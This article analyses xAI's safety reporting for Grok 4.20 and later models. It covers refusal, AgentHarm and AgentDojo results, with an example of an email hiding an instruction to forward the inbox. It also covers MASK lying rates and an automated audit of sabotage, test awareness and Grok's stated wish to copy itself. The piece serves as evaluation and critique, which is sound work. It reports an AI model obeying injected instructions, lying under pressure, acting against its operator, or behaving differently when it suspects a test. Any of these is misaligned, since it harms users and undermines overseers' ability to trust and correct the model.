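xAI published its own measure for a later model in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). The "epistemic bias" test compares a model's answers to opposing versions of the same question. It counts as bias any answer that presents the facts more favorably to one side, or gives an opinion where the model should stay neutral. Grok 4.5 had a bias rate of 20.4%, or about one in five, which the company calls "contained". The card doesn't give the questions, their number or any rival's score, although it compares Grok with rivals on most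 of its coding tests.

The definition is sensible, but it fits badly with how Musk and his supporters promoted Grok 4.20. If a model should stay neutral on whether a president was right to order a military strike, Grok's one-word "yes" would count as bias.

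## What xAI's safety report found

xAI dated its safety report on Grok 4.20, an eight-page model card, 7 April 2026. In xAI's own tests, the model refused almost every harmful request in chat and lied under pressure less often than Grok 4. It did much worse as an agent with tools. It went along with 30% of harmful tasks and obeyed a third of the malicious instructions hidden in its data, and both figures were far higher than for earlier Groks. Two outside tests were also less favorable than xAI's.

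### A report seven weeks after the beta

The card came 49 days after the public beta opened and 28 days after developers got the model. xAI's record on this is uneven.

| Model | Release | Date of model card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 |
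| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |

The August date for Grok 4 is the date of the card's last update, so xAI may have published a first version earlier. It had not done so by 17 July 2025, when Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that safety reports were standard in the industry.

xAI's own rules set no deadline. Its safety policy at the time of the beta was xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December. It describes reviews before deployment that cover test results and how well the safeguards work. On publication it is vaguer. xAI "may publish" results, and would share them with "relevant audiences" after major releases. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company promises a detailed card for each frontier model, again without a date.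 So xAI could have kept to its framework by testing the model before February and publishing later. In the card it mentions tests throughout training but doesn't date them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is stricter. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. xAI's card opens with exactly these items, so xAI probably wrote it with the law in mind, but the card appears to have been published later than the law requires.

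xAI could defend the delay in three ways. The law doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That exception might cover an opt-in beta, but it is unlikely to cover the developers who were paying for the model from 10 March. The law also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing, and xAI hasn't disclosed the figure for Grok 4.20. Finally, xAI may have already posted the required details somewhere else. Public objections to the delay are hard to find.

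### Refusing in chat, complying as an agent

In the basic misuse test, xAI sent Grok 4.20 several thousand requests that break its rules, in six languages, and had another model judge whether Grok helped. The rate at which it helped was 0.00 after rounding, and barely rose when testers added jailbreaks. To train Grok to refuse, xAI first gave it examples of reasoning about the refusal policy. It then used both harmful and harmless requests to teach Grok which ones to refuse, so that it wouldn't refuse everything that sounds sensitive.

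AgentHarm is a public test of whether a model with tools will carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. xAI ran it without jailbreaks. Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.30, meaning it refused 70% of the requests. xAI comments that "Grok 4.20 refuses most requests".

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) suggests why a model that refuses so reliably in chat might fail here. An agent's task can sound like an office chore, as in the study's example of an instruction to post a synthetic video and claim that the footage is authentic. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of AgentHarm tasks and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 95.5%. Both did better than Grok 4.20, but the study counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so the comparison with xAI's figure is rough. Claude refused only 75% of the fraud tasks and 57% of the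 copyright tasks, where the wording was often harmless.

AgentDojo tests a different danger, called prompt injection, in which the attack comes from the data an agent reads rather than from the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the time of a meeting in their email, and one message contains a line telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's line in the same stream of text and has to work out which one to obey. Grok 4.20 carried out the attacker's task at a rate of 0.33.

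That matters a lot for a model that spends much of its time reading web pages and X posts, which anyone can write. If the agent encountered three such attacks during a task, and each independently had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time.

The table also includes results for earlier models, taken from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The Grok 4.1 figures are for its reasoning version. Lower figures are better throughout.

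| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Grok 4's perfect score in chat is misleading because xAI had run only the English prompts, which it discovered while testing Grok 4.1. In tests across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests, so the fall to 0.00 was real progress.

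On the two agent tests, Grok 4.20 complied with harmful tasks about twice as often as either predecessor, and prompt injections hijacked it more than six times as often as Grok 4.1. xAI left the older figures for these tests out of the new card, so readers have to check the earlier cards to see the increases. xAI writes that safety training is "able to greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system", the same wording it used in the Grok 4.1 card, when only 5% of injections succeeded.

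Part of the change may come from how xAI ran the tests. Grok 4's low scores depended on a system prompt that contained the refusal policy and a warning about attacks. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt it used in production. The Grok 4.20 card doesn't mention either kind of prompt for these tests. If xAI tested the model without such a prompt this time, the old and new figures aren't fully comparable. In that case, developers who add no defenses of their own should expect a figure of roughly 0.33.

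### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

A model that gives a false answer may simply have the fact wrong. MASK, a public test of honesty, is designed to separate the two. xAI gives its size as 1,000 questions. Each has three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer.
2. The tester asks about the same fact separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes.
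3. The tester compares the two.

For example, a model might play a shop assistant who has to sell a phone. If it tells a customer that the phone is waterproof but says it isn't when asked neutrally, MASK counts that as a lie. If it wrongly says the phone is waterproof both times, it has made a mistake, which MASK doesn't count as a lie. MASK also doesn't count a lie when the model's neutral answers keep changing, because the model then has no stable belief to contradict.

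The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so an evasive answer lowers the rate. The test also measures something different from AA-Omniscience, on which Grok 4.20 set its record for a low hallucination rate, since a model could decline every question it is unsure of and still lie about facts it knows.

Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of the MASK questions, against 43% for Grok 4. xAI left Grok 4.1 out of the comparison, although that model's 49% rate would have made the improvement look larger. With 1,000 questions, a 16-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. But xAI used "a modified version" of MASK for Grok 4.20 and doesn't describe the changes. Its figure for Grok 4 is the same one it published in 2025. If xAI reused that result, the two models were tested on different versions.

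The result also satisfied xAI's framework, which required a dishonesty rate below 50%. That limit is very lenient, and Grok 4.1 met it with a rate of 49%.

### An audit by other models

xAI also ran an automated audit with a tool it built on Petri, a program from Anthropic. As *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes it, Petri uses three models. The auditor invents a situation, including the user's messages and the responses of any tools, and tries to draw out a particular behavior. The target is the model under test. The judge then scores what the target did. xAI's staff wrote the starting scenarios by hand, and the tool developed them into detailed ones.

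| Behavior | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cooperates with misuse as an agent | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Same, when the system prompt encourages it | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Validates a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Acts against the user | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Acts against xAI | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Says it may be in a test | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

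Most of the changes are improvements, especially over Grok 4.1. The exception is the third row, where a system prompt encouraged misuse and Grok 4.20 cooperated in about a third of cases, twice as often as Grok 4.

xAI attributes this to better instruction following, and suggests that the same ability may have made the model more honest on MASK. One cause could well produce both effects. In its system prompts, xAI tells its models not to deceive users, and a model that keeps more closely to its prompt will lie less. If a developer swaps in a prompt for running scams, the model will keep more closely to that one too. Better instruction following gives more power to whoever writes the system prompt.

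This explanation fits the audit better than it fits MASK. MASK replaces the system prompt with one that can pressure the model to lie, so a more obedient model might be expected to do worse. Another possible explanation is training, during which xAI had a model judge Grok's behavior and cut the reward when Grok was deceptive. That should reduce lying regardless of the prompt.

Obedience may also explain the fall in sabotage, xAI's term for acting unprompted against the people in charge. In one audit scenario, an agent with wide powers finds evidence that its operator is deliberately flooding a village. Many people would want the agent to intervene, but xAI counts intervention as a risk, presumably because an agent acting on its own judgment could misread an innocent situation. An agent with a lower sabotage rate is more predictable but also less likely to stop a real atrocity.

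In another part of the audit, xAI asked Grok what it would do if it had no duties or constraints. It said it would want to modify itself, become more intelligent, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. It consistently denied being conscious. Large models are trained on a lot of science fiction about machines that improve and copy themselves, so these answers are weak evidence of what Grok would do with real tools. xAI doesn't report how often Grok expressed these desires.

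The audit's figures are best for comparing one Grok model with another. Results of such audits "can be sensitive to the context the auditor is given", as the full title of *Audit tools of the trade* notes, so a 0.14 reported by another company may not be comparable. xAI doesn't report the number of scenarios or margins of error. In 9% of cases, Grok said it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledges that it may have recognized other tests without saying so. If Grok behaves better when it suspects a test, all of these rates would be too low.

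### Biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion

The card's last set of tests measures knowledge that could help either a researcher or an attacker. xAI ran them with safeguards removed, so the scores show what the model could do if those safeguards failed.

Grok 4.20 matched or beat the human baseline on most biology and chemistry tests. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, it scored 91%, compared with 61% for people. In chemistry, the scores were 90% and 43%. It matched people at working out why laboratory procedures had failed (79%). It scored lower than people at reading figures from biology papers (66% compared with 77%), but higher than Grok 4, which scored 29%. xAI cautions that a specialist in the exact subject would probably beat these baselines.

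xAI's text and table disagree about one test. CloningScenarios asks multi-step questions about genetic cloning, and xAI writes that the model "performs worse than human baselines" on it. In the table, Grok 4.20 scores 0.67 and people score 0.60. The statement was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 0.46, and xAI used the same sentence in that model's card. It evidently carried the sentence over without updating it. The slip is small, but it understates the model's ability in the field where xAI says the potential for harm is greatest.

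The framework's second numerical limit required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1's filter for such questions missed 3% of those on biology and none on chemistry, but when the tester added a prompt injection, it missed 20% on biology and 12% on chemistry. For Grok 4.20, xAI reports only that the filter "refuses almost all direct requests", a sentence that also appears in the older card. Because xAI gives no figure, nobody outside the company can check whether the model met the limit.

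Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the 40 hacking exercises in CyBench, about four more than Grok 4, which solved 43%. xAI concludes that the model doesn't substantially increase the risk of attacks because it "does not exceed the current frontier", which only means that other companies' models were at least as dangerous.

In the persuasion test, Grok has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret word without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against a small older Grok, down from 13% for Grok 4. The low win rate is mildly reassuring, but xAI calls the game particularly simple, and the result is weak evidence of how well the model could change a person's mind in a long conversation.

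### Who did the testing

xAI concludes that, with its safeguards, Grok 4.20 does "not pose significantly more risk than prior generations of models". The chat, honesty and sabotage results support this. The results on AgentHarm and AgentDojo point the other way, and xAI doesn't explain how it weighed them.

Nearly all the evidence in the safety report comes from xAI. Several of the tests are public, but xAI ran them, and the chat requests, jailbreaks and audit scenarios are private. xAI invited outside testers to probe the model's refusals and look for deception and scheming, but it doesn't name them or report what they found. They tested an early version of the checkpoint, so they would have missed any problem that appeared later in training.

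The team of agents is the product's main selling point, but xAI reported separate results for it only on chat refusals, sycophancy and calibration, not on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, MASK or the audit. The most serious gap is prompt injection. A team reads more web pages than a single agent, so it has more chances to encounter a planted instruction, and a sub-agent that follows one could pass it to its teammates. The leader might also catch the instruction, but xAI hasn't shown which happens more often.

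### Tests by Microsoft and university researchers

Microsoft tested the reasoning version before selling it through Azure and found it less safe than the other models in the same program. It was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content or to glorify self-harm, and jailbreaks worked "significantly" more often. Microsoft warns that even the safeguards it requires "will probably not mitigate all the risks". The warning is more credible because companies rarely speak this badly of something they sell. Microsoft's *grok-4.3*, the listing for the next model, gives a nearly identical verdict.

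This at first seems to conflict with xAI's jailbreak rates of 2% or less. The two companies probably tried different jailbreaks, and they also look for different things. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" and to answer controversial ones. Much hateful or sexual writing is legal, so Microsoft could mark as harmful a reply that xAI wants the model to give.

The most detailed outside test of mental health risks, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another model then judged whether the reply contained any of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings. The table gives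 the average rates for three groups of these behaviors.

| Behavior in replies | Original chatbots | Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Building a relationship | 67.0% | 53.4% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 11.6% | under 1% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots in these three groups, which was to be expected because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. Grok 4.20 improved least on delusions and had the highest rates of any tested model in the other two groups. Its rate of facilitating harm was almost the same as that of the original replies.

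In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 validated delusions only 2% of the time. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Moore and colleagues used the non-reasoning March checkpoint, while xAI doesn't specify which version it audited. Their "delusional" group covers four behaviors, only one of which is validation. Most importantly, their conversations already contained replies in which another chatbot had gone along with the user's delusions. Models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so Grok may have been imitating those replies. Their test is a fair measure of whether Grok can help a user out of a delusional spiral, but it is weak evidence of whether Grok would start one.

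The study's sample of eighteen people can't represent all vulnerable users, and its judge model matched human raters only 78% of the time. OpenAI and Google, whose models were in the comparison, helped fund the work. But Grok's gap with GPT-5.4 is much too large for these problems to explain easily. xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 "more frequently corrects rather than validates" delusions shouldn't be extended to long conversations that have already gone wrong.

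### What changed in later reports

xAI replaced its framework on 30 June 2026. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), safety evaluation is explicitly "a precondition" for public release, which is firmer than before. But the two numerical limits, on lying and on restricted questions, are gone. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI states that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge, yet the framework gives no figures for them.

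Other developers share this weakness. In July, the Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks of five leading developers, including xAI, had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

The later model cards are longer, but most of the added pages are about coding, engineering and office work. The Grok 4.6 card names 14 outside partners, an improvement on April's anonymous testers, but those partners mostly measured capabilities. xAI also reports more on self-harm, child safety and long jailbreak attempts.

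Its lying rates on MASK, 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, can't be compared with Grok 4.20's 27% because the scoring changed. SpaceXAI explains in a footnote that a false statement no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, since acting isn't lying. But many of MASK's situations involve a role, so the change alone could remove a large share of the lies, and xAI hasn't rescored Grok 4.20.

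The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards no longer include AgentHarm, AgentDojo or the automated audit. Grok 4.20 had got worse on the first two and had mostly improved in the audit, except when a system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI may have fixed these problems, and its newer jailbreak tests include some long attacks, but it doesn't report in either card how often an instruction hidden in a web page or an email still takes control of the model.
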